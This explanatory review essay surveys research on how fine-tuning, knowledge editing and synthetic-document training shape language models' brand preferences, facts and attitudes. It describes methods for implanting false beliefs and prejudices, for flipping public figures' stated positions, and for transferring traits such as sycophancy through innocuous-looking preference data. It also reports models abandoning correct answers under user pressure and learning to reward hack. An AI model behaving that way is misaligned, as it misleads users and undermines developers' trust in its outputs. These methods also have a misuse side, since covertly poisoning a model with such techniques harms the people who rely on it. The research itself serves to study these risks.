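All 100 Starbucks examples were critical, whereas a company in commercial training data usually gets a mixture of good and bad labels. In *A Systematic Investigation of Bias in Large Language Models for Advertising Relevance*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) changed that mixture for one retailer and examined the effect on the model's preference for it.

The model, a version of Qwen with 7 billion parameters, estimates the probability that an ad is relevant to a search. Microsoft had fine-tuned it on 700,000 labeled search-ad pairs. To test it for favoritism, Wang and colleagues took 2,000 real pairs in which the search named no company, and replaced the advertiser's name in the ad. If someone searches for "black hat", the same offer should be equally relevant whether it comes from Retailer A or Retailer C. But the model scored Retailer A, a large and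 well-known company, above four of the five others.

They then retrained the model twice. One version left out a random half of Retailer A's examples, and the other left out half of those with a "good" or "fair" label. Microsoft shifted the published scores by undisclosed constants, so the differences within each row are more informative than the scores.

| Training data | Retailer A | Average of the five others | Retailer A's advantage |
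|---|---|---|---|
| All 700,000 examples | 59.6 | 58.1 | 1.5 |
| Without a random half of Retailer A's examples | 61.7 | 60.3 | 1.4 |
| Without half of Retailer A's good and fair examples | 59.7 | 59.7 | 0.0 |

A simple calculation shows why the two cuts could have such different effects. From examples like these, a model can learn how often a name goes with a relevant ad:

relevant share = good or fair examples with the name ÷ all examples with the name

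Suppose 7,000 of Retailer A's 10,000 examples (70%) are good or fair. Randomly removing half of all the examples leaves about 3,500 good or fair ones out of 5,000, which is still 70%, so the name predicts relevance as well as before. Removing half of only the good and fair examples leaves 3,500 out of 6,500, and the share drops to 54%.

The number of examples still matters when there are few of them, as the jump from 31% to 85% in LLaVA-1.5 shows. Once a model has been trained on enough examples to learn the proportion, adding more in the same proportion has little effect.

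The evidence for this is weak, though. Wang and colleagues trained each version only once, and the random cut raised the other five retailers' scores by more than 2 points on average, although their examples were unchanged. That increase is larger than Retailer A's original lead. With the selective cut, Retailer A's score barely moved, and it lost its lead because the others rose. The direction of the result makes sense, but its size could easily be noise. The training and the test also used the same task, so the experiment examines how a model picks up a stance and can't show how far that stance spreads.

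Wang and colleagues also hid company names from the trained model and measured its performance with AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfectly separating relevant ads from irrelevant ones. AUC stayed at 0.814 for searches that didn't include a company name and fell from 0.804 to 0.766 for searches that did. The names therefore didn't improve the model's performance on searches without a company name, even though its output depended on them.

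### Familiar names win ties

Retailer A may have had an advantage from the start, because models favor well-known brands even without special training on ads. Chu and Hou (2026), in *Incumbent Advantage*, gave GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash lists of ten skincare products with the same rating, price, number of reviews and ingredients. One product had a real brand name, such as CeraVe, and the other nine had invented names. The real brand won all 670 valid trials, compared with the 10% or so expected if names made no difference.

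This preference was weak, although it looks overwhelming. The models chose the real brand in only about 3% of trials when its specifications were worse than an invented brand's. Chu and Hou estimated that an invented brand needs an extra 0.075 stars in its rating to be chosen half the time. Claude had the strongest preference for the real brand. At the smallest rating advantage tested, Claude chose the invented brand 22% of the time, compared with 83% for Gemini and 92% for GPT-4o-mini.

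When two products are otherwise equal, the brand name decides the choice. As with the word lists, forcing a choice turns a slight preference into a near-perfect score, so comparing equal products is a poor way to test a trained stance.

The models might also have been avoiding names they had never seen rather than favoring CeraVe. Chu and Hou argue that a bias against unknown names would take a large advantage to overcome. That rules out a strong bias but not a mild one. Their tests with other products are more convincing. A rival needed about 0.07 extra stars to draw level with Duracell batteries and 0.13 to draw level with Anker charging cables. A fixed penalty for unknown names should have given similar thresholds, unless ratings count for less with cables.

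### Nike when naming, Brooks when recommending

When all the brands are familiar, models often favor one that isn't the most famous. Parikh asked 102 models about brands in 42 categories, from soda to cloud providers, and varied only the request. The models had to name, choose or recommend a brand. In a fourth version, Parikh asked for a recommendation and then asked, "Which one would you pick?"

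| Request | Answers that match the model's own usual answer to "name" | Categories, out of 42, where the most common answer differs from the one for "name" |
|---|---|---|
| Name a brand | 89% | 0 |
| Choose a brand | 73% | 6 |
| Recommend a brand | 57% | 16 |
| Recommend brands, then pick one | 31% | 26 |

In the last version, Brooks replaced Nike for running shoes, Firefox replaced Chrome, Singapore Airlines replaced Delta, Signal replaced WhatsApp and KIND replaced Doritos. The brands models named were mostly market leaders, while those they picked were mostly smaller brands with a specialist following, plus a few premium ones such as Hermès. Models from different labs moved to the same new favorites. Web search didn't seem to be responsible, at least in a spot check of Claude Opus 5.5, which could search in all 42 categories but never did.

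The brand a model usually gave when asked to "name" one appeared in 83% of its lists of recommendations, often in first place, but was the final pick only 31% of the time. An earlier audit seems to disagree, perhaps because it counted the first five recommendations, and a place among those is easier to get than the final pick. Rienecker, Mpofu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs*, put about 2,000 consumer questions to three older models in March 2025. Tesla was among the first five recommendations in roughly 90% of answers about electric cars, and Samsung in at least 91% of answers about smartphones, whether the questions were about saving money or about the latest technology. In Parikh's test, the most common final pick for an electric car was Hyundai.

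Together with Chu and Hou's results, this suggests that being well known gets a brand onto the list, but another factor determines which brand wins.

The same tendency appears in judgments of films. In *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models*, Jee and Shaw (2026) had eight models choose between pairs of films. Films that critics admired but few people had seen beat box-office hits without critical standing in 66% to 88% of direct comparisons. Within each company's pair of models, the larger one had the stronger preference. The effect depended on the wording, as it did with brands, but in a different way. When the researchers asked what to recommend to a general audience, the models' rankings correlated only weakly with their own preferences (about 0.3). So the word "recommend" doesn't always bring out the specialist's choice, and mentioning the audience may be enough to change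 it.

### Favor for Claude, but not for Chrome

Parikh's categories included AI assistants, where the models' makers had their own products. Anthropic's models recommended Claude in 92% of their answers, and other labs' models recommended it in 15%.

The models did not similarly favor their labs' other products. Google's models recommended Google's search engine and Chrome less often than other labs' models did. This might be surprising, because in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, an assigned identity was enough to make a model favor the matching company. The difference may arise because a request to recommend an AI assistant, unlike a request to recommend a browser, is partly a question about the model itself. Parikh did not test that explanation.

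### When the picks change

To find out where in training the preference for Brooks over Nike arises, Parikh used three open pipelines, OLMo 3 7B, Tulu 3 8B and OLMo 3.1 32B. Their developers had released a copy of the model after each stage: pretraining, supervised fine-tuning on example answers, preference optimization and reinforcement learning.

Each copy got a short list with the brand that models usually name, the brand they usually pick and a third option. Parikh started the reply with "I'd pick" and measured the probability that each brand would come next. The score is the probability of the usual pick relative to that of the usually named brand, averaged over the 26 categories where those two brands differ.

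| Model | After supervised fine-tuning | Change at preference optimization | 90% interval for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 52% | +24 points | 16 to 33 |
| Tulu 3 8B | 58% | +11 points | 6 to 16 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 57% | +16 points | 7 to 25 |

Supervised fine-tuning had left the figures near where pretraining put them, and reinforcement learning did not shift them much afterward.

Tulu's base model, which had only been pretrained, already associated Firefox with recommendations. It completed "If you want a good web browser, I recommend" with Firefox in 13 of 20 attempts, whereas it completed "A well-known web browser is" with Chrome in 10. Preference optimization therefore seems to have strengthened an association that the model had already learned from people's writing.

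The largest shift in the table is the least certain. When Parikh had OLMo 3 7B write out its picks from its own lists of recommendations, the usual pick's share rose only from 34% to 36% at preference optimization, and then to 42% at reinforcement learning. The probabilities had suggested a 14-point jump on the same lists. In the other two models, written answers and probabilities roughly agreed.

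### Ketchup, pesto and almost no brands

The preference data hardly mentioned Brooks or Firefox, so direct praise for them is an unlikely explanation. Parikh searched OLMo 3's 260,000 preference pairs for advice requests in the 26 categories. Three of the better answers and one of the worse answers recommended the brand that models usually pick. In the supervised fine-tuning data, the usual brands led 43 to 8, so those examples would, if anything, have taught the opposite preference. The search could not detect indirect associations, such as praise for independent companies in answers about something else.

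The shift also went beyond brands. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) asked 105 models for one-word answers in everyday categories such as trees, and found that they often gave the same answer when many were possible. Asked to "pick a word", they wrote "serendipity" 46% of the time. The brand study reused those categories and compared requests to "name" something with requests to "choose" something. Asked to choose a sauce, OLMo 3 7B answered pesto with a probability of 5% after pretraining, 27% after supervised fine-tuning and 67% after preference optimization, while ketchup fell from 72% to 6%. Across 23 such categories, all three models moved toward the less obvious answer during preference optimization, though OLMo 3.1 32B had already started during supervised fine-tuning.

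In the company experiment, a stance toward Starbucks did not spread beyond Starbucks. Here, the models acquired many stances toward brands and sauces while learning which answers are better, though nobody trained any of those stances. This is an unusual form of spread, and without a trained stance to compare against, there is no spread ratio to calculate.

### Who decides which answer is better

Parikh suspects that the brand preferences come from the judge models, which decide which of two answers is better. If a judge consistently rewards answers that sound discerning, a model might learn to be discerning about sauces too. Tulu's developers had GPT-4o rate the answers, so Parikh looked at cases where GPT-4o recommends a different brand from the one Tulu's base model favors. In those cases, preference optimization moved Tulu 8 points toward GPT-4o's brand (90% interval: 2 to 14).

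This explanation has several problems. Parikh queried the current GPT-4o, not the 2024 version that rated Tulu's data. For OLMo, a similar test using the recommendations of Qwen 3 32B, which wrote many of the better answers, showed changes of −4 and +3 points, neither distinguishable from zero. A judge rated only half of OLMo's pairs. In the other half, the better answer is the one from Qwen 3 32B and the worse one comes from a much smaller model. If judges were the main cause, one might expect the largest shift in Tulu, where a judge rated everything, but Tulu had the smallest.

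A model acting as a judge can in principle pass on a preference to the model it judges. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026), one model wrote sequences of numbers, and a copy of it, instructed to love a certain animal, judged them. The judge's labels alone made the first model favor cats or lions, though the effect was weak for pandas. These labels were based on the judge's internal probabilities and favored the numbers that the instruction made more likely. When the same judge instead read two answers and stated which was better, as judges normally do, the preference did not transfer. GPT-4o's written ratings for Tulu are closer to this second method.

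The models that write the answers are another possible source. Blank, Ying and colleagues studied the same OLMo 3 7B data in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026). They found that the model abandoned a correct answer under pressure from the user 12% of the time before preference optimization and 32% after, although the data contained no explicit examples of this. Most of the increase came from the half of the data without a judge. When they swapped the labels in that half, so that the small model's answers counted as better, the rate fell to 0.6%.

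The mathematics of the training method explains how this can happen. Direct preference optimization, the method in all three pipelines, treats a model as if it assigned each answer *y* a reward:

reward(*y*) = β × ln(probability of *y* now ÷ probability of *y* before this stage)

The constant β controls the strength of the update. If model C writes all the better answers and model R all the worse ones, the reward that best fits the labels is ln(probability of *y* under C ÷ probability of *y* under R). Training therefore favors everything that C is more likely to write than R, including habits unrelated to quality, even if no single pair shows them. When Blank and colleagues removed up to 60,000 of the most suspicious pairs, the sycophancy barely changed.

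Ordinary preference data can train other traits into a model in the same way. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a method that trains a trait, such as sycophancy, into a model by selecting existing preference pairs with no visible connection to that trait. The method works even when the model used to select the pairs differs from the model being trained.

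The data used at a training stage may matter more than the stage itself. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compared three versions of OLMo 3 and found that the variety of answers dropped most at supervised fine-tuning when the examples came from only two models, and at preference optimization when the examples came from many sources. The stage at which brand preferences arise might also depend on the data.

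Blank and colleagues measured sycophancy, not brand preferences, so their result doesn't prove that the same mechanism led Brooks to beat Nike. But it does suggest why Parikh's test on OLMo found no shift toward the favorite brand of Qwen 3 32B. If training favors what distinguishes the large model's writing from the small model's, it wouldn't boost a brand that is the favorite of both. The brands to watch would then be those that the large model recommends more often than the small one.

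## Editing facts about one person

Knowledge editing changes one fact in a trained model, such as a person's profession, by altering the weights directly or by very narrow training. It is more limited than training on a hundred critical examples about Boeing, which changes many weights and makes it hard to say why some answers changed and others did not. Researchers have checked in detail what else changes after an edit. Facts differ from attitudes, but if a model can't learn a new birthplace for someone without getting that person's job wrong, a stance toward the person may also be hard to confine.

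### A layer as a store of keys and values

A language model passes text through a stack of layers, each of which represents every piece of a word as a long list of numbers. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) looked for the layers where GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, recalls facts. They gave it 1,000 factual statements to complete, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". They then scrambled the numbers for the subject's name, which lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average, and restored the original numbers for one layer and one piece of a word at a time. Restoring them in a middle layer, at the last piece of the name, recovered up to 8.7 of those points.

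Meng and colleagues treated part of a middle layer as a store of keys and values. The key is a list of numbers that represents the subject. Multiplying it by the layer's weight matrix W gives the value, another list, which contains what the model has learned about the subject. Their method, ROME (rank-one model editing), changes W so that one subject's key gives a different value.

Suppose the edit is "Pierre Curie's area of work is medicine", when he was in fact a physicist. Let kₑ be the key for Pierre Curie and vₑ a value that makes "medicine" the likely next word. The new matrix W′ has to satisfy W′kₑ = vₑ and should change the values of all other keys as little as possible. This problem has an exact solution:

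W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹kₑ)ᵀ

Λ = (vₑ − Wkₑ) ÷ ((C⁻¹kₑ)ᵀkₑ)

The term vₑ − Wkₑ is the difference between the value the editor wants and the value the layer currently outputs. C equals KKᵀ, where the columns of K are the keys of other subjects, so C captures which directions are common among keys. Meng and colleagues estimated C from Wikipedia text. C⁻¹ is the inverse of C, and ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row. Multiplying a column by a row gives a matrix of rank one, which gives the method its name.

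The same formula shows what happens to somebody else, whose key is k:

change in that person's value = *s* × (vₑ − Wkₑ), where *s* = (C⁻¹kₑ)ᵀk ÷ ((C⁻¹kₑ)ᵀkₑ)

*s* is 1 for the edited person and 0 for a person whose key does not overlap with the edited person's key. It works like a spread ratio for a single layer.

In a small invented example, a layer's keys and values each have two numbers. The values measure how strongly the layer suggests "engineer" and "lawyer". W has the rows (1, 1) and (0, 0), so the layer initially suggests "engineer" for everyone. C is the identity matrix, so it drops out of the formula. An editor wants the founder of Brindle Motors, whose key is (1, 0), to be a lawyer, so vₑ is (0, 1). The gap is then (−1, 1), and W′ has the rows (0, 1) and (1, 0).

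| Person | Key | *s* | Value before | Value after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brindle's founder | (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Founder of a rival carmaker | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 | (1.4, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| A bridge builder | (0, 1) | 0 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |

Nobody edited the facts about the rival, but the layer's output for him now supports "lawyer" more strongly than "engineer". Real keys have thousands of numbers, and C⁻¹ reduces the weight of directions that many keys share, so *s* is usually much smaller than 0.8. Later layers can also outweigh the error.

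The edit is more likely to change the founder's other traits than the rival's profession. The model reads from left to right, so the key at the end of her name can't depend on the words after it. The model therefore retrieves the same new value, with *s* equal to 1, for both "The founder's area of work is" and "The founder's birthplace is". When searching for vₑ, Meng and colleagues tried to limit this by penalizing changes in how the model continues the subject's name followed by "is a". The penalty protects the general idea of who the subject is, but not any particular trait.

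### Three tests of an edit

Suppose the edit changes the founder's birthplace from Turin to Lyon. The first test is whether the model answers "Lyon", even when the question is reworded. The second is whether facts that follow from the edit also change, so that the model names France as her country of birth. The third is whether unrelated facts stay the same, such as what she studied and where other people were born. A method can pass any one of these tests and fail the others.

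Meng and colleagues built CounterFact to test whether edits worked and whether they left the model's answers about similar subjects unchanged. It contains 21,919 false statements, each with rephrased versions and with questions about other subjects for which the original answer is true. The table shows how often GPT-2 XL gave the desired answer a higher probability than the undesired one.

| Method | New fact | New fact, rephrased | Similar subjects keep the old answer |
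|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22% | 25% | 78% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100% | 88% | 40% |
| ROME | 100% | 96% | 75% |

After the edit about Pierre Curie, models edited with two competing methods also described the physicist Robert Millikan as a medical scientist. The model edited with ROME still described him as an astronomer, the same mistake the unedited model had made. This suggests that an edit can change the intended fact with little effect on facts about other people.

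Two studies from 2023 showed that these tests had been too easy. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) tested whether editing one fact also changed the facts that depend on it. Their benchmark, RippleEdits, uses 2,000 recent facts, 1,000 random ones and 1,000 about popular subjects, with about 19 to 27 questions per edit. If an edit gives the musician Prince a new brother, for example, the model should name Prince when asked about the brother's siblings, and include the brother's profession when asked what Prince's siblings do. It should also include the brother when the question uses Prince's full name or calls him the founder of Paisley Park Records. Its answers should still include Prince's existing sister, and its answer about his mother should not change. Cohen and colleagues counted only edits that had worked and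 questions that the model had answered correctly beforehand.

Methods that change weights averaged between 38% and 66% accuracy. Models nearly always handled the alternative names but often missed logical consequences, especially for well-known subjects. With ROME on GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, accuracy on logical consequences was 53.8% for random subjects and 5.5% for popular ones. Cohen and colleagues suggest that popular subjects are harder because so many other facts depend on them. Starting the prompt with "Imagine that" and the new fact worked better than ROME, by 29 points on LLaMA.

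Their results for facts that should not have changed are more relevant to a stance. After ROME edited one fact about a subject, GPT-2 XL correctly answered 38% of the questions about unrelated facts concerning the same subject, averaged over the three groups of edits. It had answered all of these questions correctly before the edit. The figures for the two other methods were 34% and 39%. CounterFact had missed this loss because it tested other subjects.

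In *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023) found a different weakness in CounterFact, which is that its questions about other subjects never mention the edited one. The researchers put the edited sentence before each question, so a prompt would read, "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English. The native language of Montesquieu is". The table shows how often GPT-J preferred the correct answer (here, French) to the one from the edit (English).

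| Method | Question alone | After the edited sentence |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 83% | 63% |
| Constrained fine-tuning of one layer | 79% | 54% |
| ROME | 79% | 33% |
| MEMIT, which spreads a ROME-style edit over several layers | 82% | 40% |

The extra sentence misleads even the unedited model, so ROME should be compared with that model's 63%. ROME is only 4 points worse than no edit when the question is asked alone, but 30 points worse when the edited sentence comes first. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues call such edits "loud facts". In their example, an edit changes the Louvre's location to Rome, and if the prompt first mentions the Louvre, a smaller GPT-2 model completes "Obama was born in" with "Rome".

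They also compared the model's probabilities for every possible next word, before and after the edit, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

divergence = sum over all words *w* of P(*w*) × ln(P(*w*) ÷ P′(*w*))

P is the unedited model's probability for a word, and P′ is the edited model's. The divergence between them includes changes that comparing two answers would miss, such as a higher probability for "Vatican" after the Louvre edit. The divergence for ROME on GPT-J was about five times as large when the edited sentence was placed before the prompt as it was without that sentence.

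A test of a trained stance could go wrong in the same way. A model that praises Brindle might rate a rival's cars fairly when asked about them alone, but unfairly once Brindle has come up in the conversation. Grok's comparison of Musk with LeBron James came from a thread that was already about Musk.

### One attribute changes, and the description with it

A model can lose facts about a person without its attitude toward them getting worse. Halevy, Sotnikova and colleagues (2024) came closer to measuring an attitude in *Flex Tape Can't Fix That*. They changed one biographical attribute of a person in the model, then checked another attribute and how the model described the person. An answer counted as correct if the right attribute had the highest probability among the candidates. The figures are for GPT-J. The MEND method trains a second network to work out the weight changes.

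| Edited attribute | Attribute tested | Before | Fine-tuning | MEND | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Field of work | 24% | 17% | 2% | 7% |
| Birthplace | Field of work | 22% | 19% | 15% | 12% |
| Citizenship | Field of work | 18% | 20% | 8% | 13% |
| Field of work | Citizenship | 28% | 27% | 11% | 20% |
| Field of work | Gender | 100% | 100% | 99% | 100% |

General damage to what the model knows about the person would explain most of these results. Editing a birthplace also made the model get people's professions wrong, and in Llama 2 it did more harm than editing gender, with a drop of 38 points compared with 32. The figures count wrong answers but don't record which professions the model gave instead, so the first row doesn't show a sexist pattern such as rejecting the idea that a woman was a physicist. Gender may survive every edit because first names reveal it.

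The descriptions are better evidence. Three annotators compared 252 pairs of texts that GPT-J had written about people before and after MEMIT edits. A positive score means that a flaw was more present after the edit. Sexism scored 0.51 after gender edits, but only 0.03 after edits to the field of work and 0.004 after edits to citizenship. Xenophobia scored 0.17 after citizenship edits and about −0.01 after the other two kinds. Each flaw increased most after edits that made the person a member of the group it targets. Most gender edits changed a man to a woman, and most citizenship edits changed a European citizenship to one in Asia, the Middle East or Africa. This pattern is evidence against general damage to the model, which should have increased both flaws after every kind of edit.

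After an edit changed the physicist Arthur Schawlow's gender to female, a text about him began, "Arthur Leonard Schawlow is a female cat." The edit didn't target any opinion about Schawlow. Arthur is an unusual name for a woman, so the model may have generated something female that could plausibly have that name. This could explain part of the effect without contempt. Separate results for edits from female to male would help test this explanation, but Halevy and colleagues don't give them. The annotators also looked at only one model and one editing method.

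Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Can Editing LLMs Inject Harm?*, edited a prejudice directly into models by inserting one sentence, such as "Poor performer in math is female". They then asked questions that didn't include enough information to answer. In one, a man and a woman are late for a meeting, and the model has to say which of them is the secretary. The inserted sentence made models more biased on other questions about gender and even on questions about race.

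The scoring allows a simpler explanation than the apparent spread of an attitude from one group to another. Answers that named anyone counted as biased, while "unknown" and similar answers counted as unbiased. The edit itself replaced "unknown" with "female", so a model could have learned to give a definite answer instead of "unknown", which would raise its bias score on every subject. Grok's choice of Musk in degrading contests raised a similar doubt.

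### Editing opinions

Researchers have also tried to edit both the opinions a model attributes to a public figure and the opinions the model itself expresses.

In *Can Factual Opinions Be Edited (Manipulated) in Large Language Models?*, Cao, Yin and colleagues (2026) collected 2,178 recorded positions of 261 public figures, mostly on American political issues, and edited models to state the opposite. GPT-4.1 gave each answer 2 points if it stated the new position with consistent evidence, 1 if it stated the position but the evidence was missing or contradictory, and 0 if it didn't state the position.

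Most edits were shallow. The editing method ROME scored 0.99 on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The edited model chose the new position in 95% of multiple-choice questions, but in only 33% when it first had to analyze the evidence. After an edit, the Mistral model wrote that Kamala Harris supports an absolute right to own guns, then cited her bill to ban assault weapons, because the edit had changed the statement but not the knowledge behind the original position.

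The side effects were much larger. Cao and colleagues asked the model about the same person's positions on other issues, and about other people's positions on the same issue. On these questions, a high score means the model still gave the original, correct position.

| Llama 3.1 | New position | Same person, other issues | Other people, same issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.04 | 1.73 | 1.74 |
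| ROME | 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.75 |
| ROME with evidence | 1.64 | 0.29 | 1.46 |
| LoRA | 1.00 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

Every answer that states the correct position gets at least 1 point, so an average of 0.08 means that at most 8% of the answers about the same person still stated it. This is consistent with how keys retrieve values. Questions about guns and taxes can both begin "What is Kamala Harris's opinion on", so they share a key and retrieve the changed value in full. A question about John Kerry has a different key and retrieves only part of the change.

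For the third row, Cao and colleagues asked the edited model for evidence supporting its new position, then repeated the edit with that invented evidence included. This made the false position more convincing and protected the model's answers about other people, but the model still got most of the same person's other positions wrong. Its scores on general reasoning tests barely changed, so an ordinary check would not have revealed these errors.

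The LoRA result is surprising given the company experiment, in which LoRA made models hostile to Starbucks without changing their answers about Boeing. Cao and colleagues trained on a single statement, while Liao and colleagues used 100 varied examples and 100 balanced ones on other topics. A model trained on one statement can succeed by repeating it in reply to any prompt. This explanation is uncertain because the two studies used different models and scores, but it suggests that less training data does not mean less spread.

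*Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2022) is an earlier study that included edits to a model's own opinions. One task was to change the sentiment a chatbot expressed about one topic without affecting other topics. After the edit "Topic: bananas. Sentiment: negative", a small chatbot's replies changed from expressing love for bananas to calling them too sweet. The method, SERAC, stores the edit separately and leaves the chatbot's weights unchanged. A classifier estimates the probability that a new question falls within the edit's scope. If the probability is at least 0.5, a second model answers with the edit included in its input. Otherwise, the original chatbot answers.

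This confines the new opinion as well as the classifier can recognize its scope, but somebody still has to define that scope. A question about banana bread is probably in scope. If the edit is "Brindle's founder: positive", it is unclear whether a question about the founder's poetry is in scope.

Later work has tried more extreme changes. In an example from *Learning to Edit Knowledge via Instruction-based Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2026), a model is told that Adolf Hitler was a saint and answers that he was "a great contributor to human history". Its written reasoning refers to what it was told, so this is closer to following an instruction than to acquiring an opinion. *CounterMoral* (2026) applies ROME and other editing methods to moral judgments, taking the key from the phrase that describes an action. These edits would therefore be expected to disturb judgments of similar actions rather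 than similar people.

### Teaching a fact through documents

A method that teaches a fact more thoroughly might avoid some of these problems. In synthetic-document training, a language model writes thousands of news articles, textbook passages and other texts that treat a false fact as true, and researchers fine-tune the target model on them. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) did this in *Believe It or Not* with Llama 3.3 70B and 24 false facts, using 40,000 synthetic documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages for each fact. One false fact was that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F.

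The researchers measured how deeply the model believed a fact in three ways, where "believe" describes behavior and internal activations, not an experience. First, they tested whether the model used the fact in related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. Second, they tested whether the model held to the fact when challenged, including by a prompt stating that the model's recent training had been false and by another model that argued against the fact for four turns. Third, they trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to see whether the activations for the implanted fact resembled those for things the model took to be true.

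Facts from invented documents usually passed all three tests if they were plausible. Models defended them in debates and cited supporting details from the documents. Longer reasoning made little difference. Models could apply facts given only in a prompt to related tasks, but often abandoned them when challenged. AlphaEdit, a later relative of ROME, did poorly on all three tests.

Absurd implanted facts did not hold up well under testing. A model trained on the false claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to find errors in a text. Stricter probes, trained specifically to detect implanted falsehoods, caught most of the implanted facts, but missed all those about events after the model's original training data ended and three of five about earlier events. Implanted facts held up best when little of the model's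 existing knowledge contradicted them. If the same is true of praise, a stance toward an unknown founder should be easier to implant than one toward Musk.

When Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents fixed but made them more varied, the model's answers to direct questions hardly changed, but it used the fact much more in related reasoning. So two models can repeat a fact equally well but differ in how much they use it elsewhere. A spread ratio would show this difference, because its denominator would be the same for both models.

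Training a model on documents about a fact can also make it bring up that fact too readily. One implanted fact was that the ALS drug Relyvrio had excellent trial results and unanimous support in its approval vote. Without countermeasures, the trained model mentioned Relyvrio when asked how the US Food and Drug Administration generally evaluates drugs for rare neurological diseases. Such mentions could promote the drug, although nobody had trained the model to recommend anything. Mixing ordinary web pages into the training data made them less common. So did starting each document with a special tag that the model wasn't trained to predict, which let it associate the frequent mentions of Relyvrio with the tag. The count included every mention, favorable or not, so it measures how readily the drug came up rather than the model's attitude toward it.

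A more recent method tries to avoid a separate training run for every fact. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained one model on documents about thousands of false facts, with each document's fact in a marked part of the prompt. They then put new false facts in that part. The model treated these as its own knowledge in 9% of answers before training, 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000. But when a user questioned its answer twice, it stood by these facts less reliably than models trained on each fact separately.

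### Side effects on everything else

Training on documents can also disturb a model's judgment of unrelated names. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, trained models on documents that described one of four hidden behaviors, such as promoting themselves or caring about animal welfare. The models learned to accept the invented companies and products in these documents as real. They also became more willing to accept other fictional things as real, which Nutter and colleagues call "reality drift". In Qwen3-14B, the average probability of calling Harry Potter real rose from 1% to 55%.

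The models' preferences also became less definite. Nutter and colleagues had each model choose between pairs drawn from 500 items, fitted a probability P that it prefers one item to the other, and averaged

decisiveness = |2P − 1|

A model that prefers tea to coffee 90% of the time has a decisiveness of 0.8 on that pair, and one that chooses at random has a decisiveness of 0. Qwen3-14B's average across all pairs fell from 0.65 to 0.33. A drop like this can make any test of a trained stance misleading. If a model trained on articles about Brindle stops preferring a rival's cars, it may now favor Brindle, or its preferences may have weakened in general. This is another reason to compare the model with a copy trained on neutral articles.

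Nutter and colleagues reduced the damage by training the model on the documents right after pretraining, before it had learned to be an assistant, and then adding the resulting weight changes to the finished model. With this method, which they call grafting, the figure for Harry Potter was 25% and decisiveness was 0.45. The model treated the invented companies as real as much as before, but it showed the trained behavior somewhat less, and a larger Llama model showed it much less. Some apparent spread can therefore come from when the training takes place rather than from its content.

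### Where facts and attitudes part ways

When a fact about a person changes, some other answers must logically change with it. If a company's founder was born in Lyon, she was born in France, and a model that still gives Italy as her birthplace is wrong. A change in attitude has few such consequences. If a model starts expressing admiration for the founder, nothing follows about her intelligence, so there is no correct answer to compare with its new assessment of how intelligent she is. Editing facts can therefore show how a change affects other answers about the same person, but it can't establish how much admiration should affect them.

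Facts can also justify an attitude. A model that has learned from documents that Brindle's cars have the best crash record should recommend them to a worried parent. That would be ordinary reasoning, but if the model also rated the founder's poetry more highly, that would be a halo effect. An experiment could separate the two by implanting a flattering fact in one copy of a model and an equally surprising but neutral fact in another, then asking both to rate the poetry. Slocum and colleagues note that their study did not cover beliefs about what is good or right.

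Even a belief about what is good may not change how a model behaves. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) used about 56,000 documents to teach Llama 3.3 70B that reward hacking is compatible with being a well-behaved assistant because it helps developers find flaws in tasks. Reward hacking means exploiting such flaws to get a high score. The documents were meant to let the model learn to reward hack without the broad misalignment seen in models trained on insecure code, but they did not prevent it. Nutter and colleagues cite other studies in which documents improved later behavior, but those studies used them before training the model as an assistant. The documents a model has been trained on about a person or a practice can therefore be a poor guide to how it will act, at least when that training comes late.

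## Fictional entities known only from training documents

A model trained to criticize Boeing had already been trained on a lot of text about Boeing. Researchers avoid this complication by inventing an entity, as they did with Kingo and Ramp AI, so that they can trace how far the information in their own training documents spreads.

### Pangolin answers in German

Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, invented seven chatbots, each with one task. Pangolin answers in German, Aardvark replies to a country's name with its calling code, and Quokka responds to everything with "I am helpful, harmless, and honest". The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on descriptions of these chatbots, but not on examples of their replies. The test prompt contained only a chatbot's name and a question, such as "What's the weather like?". It didn't mention German, so replying in German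 required out-of-context reasoning. Grok's searches for Musk's opinions probably required it too.

After training on 300 copies of one sentence describing each chatbot, GPT-3 performed the right task at most 6% of the time, compared with 2% before training. The researchers attributed the difference to noise in the grading. Training instead on 300 ChatGPT paraphrases of each description, such as "Want German? Talk to Pangolin", raised accuracy to 17%. Adding 50 worked examples for each of three other chatbots raised it to 37%, or 42% with a prompt format that let the model write out a line of reasoning first. Worked examples without paraphrases had no effect.

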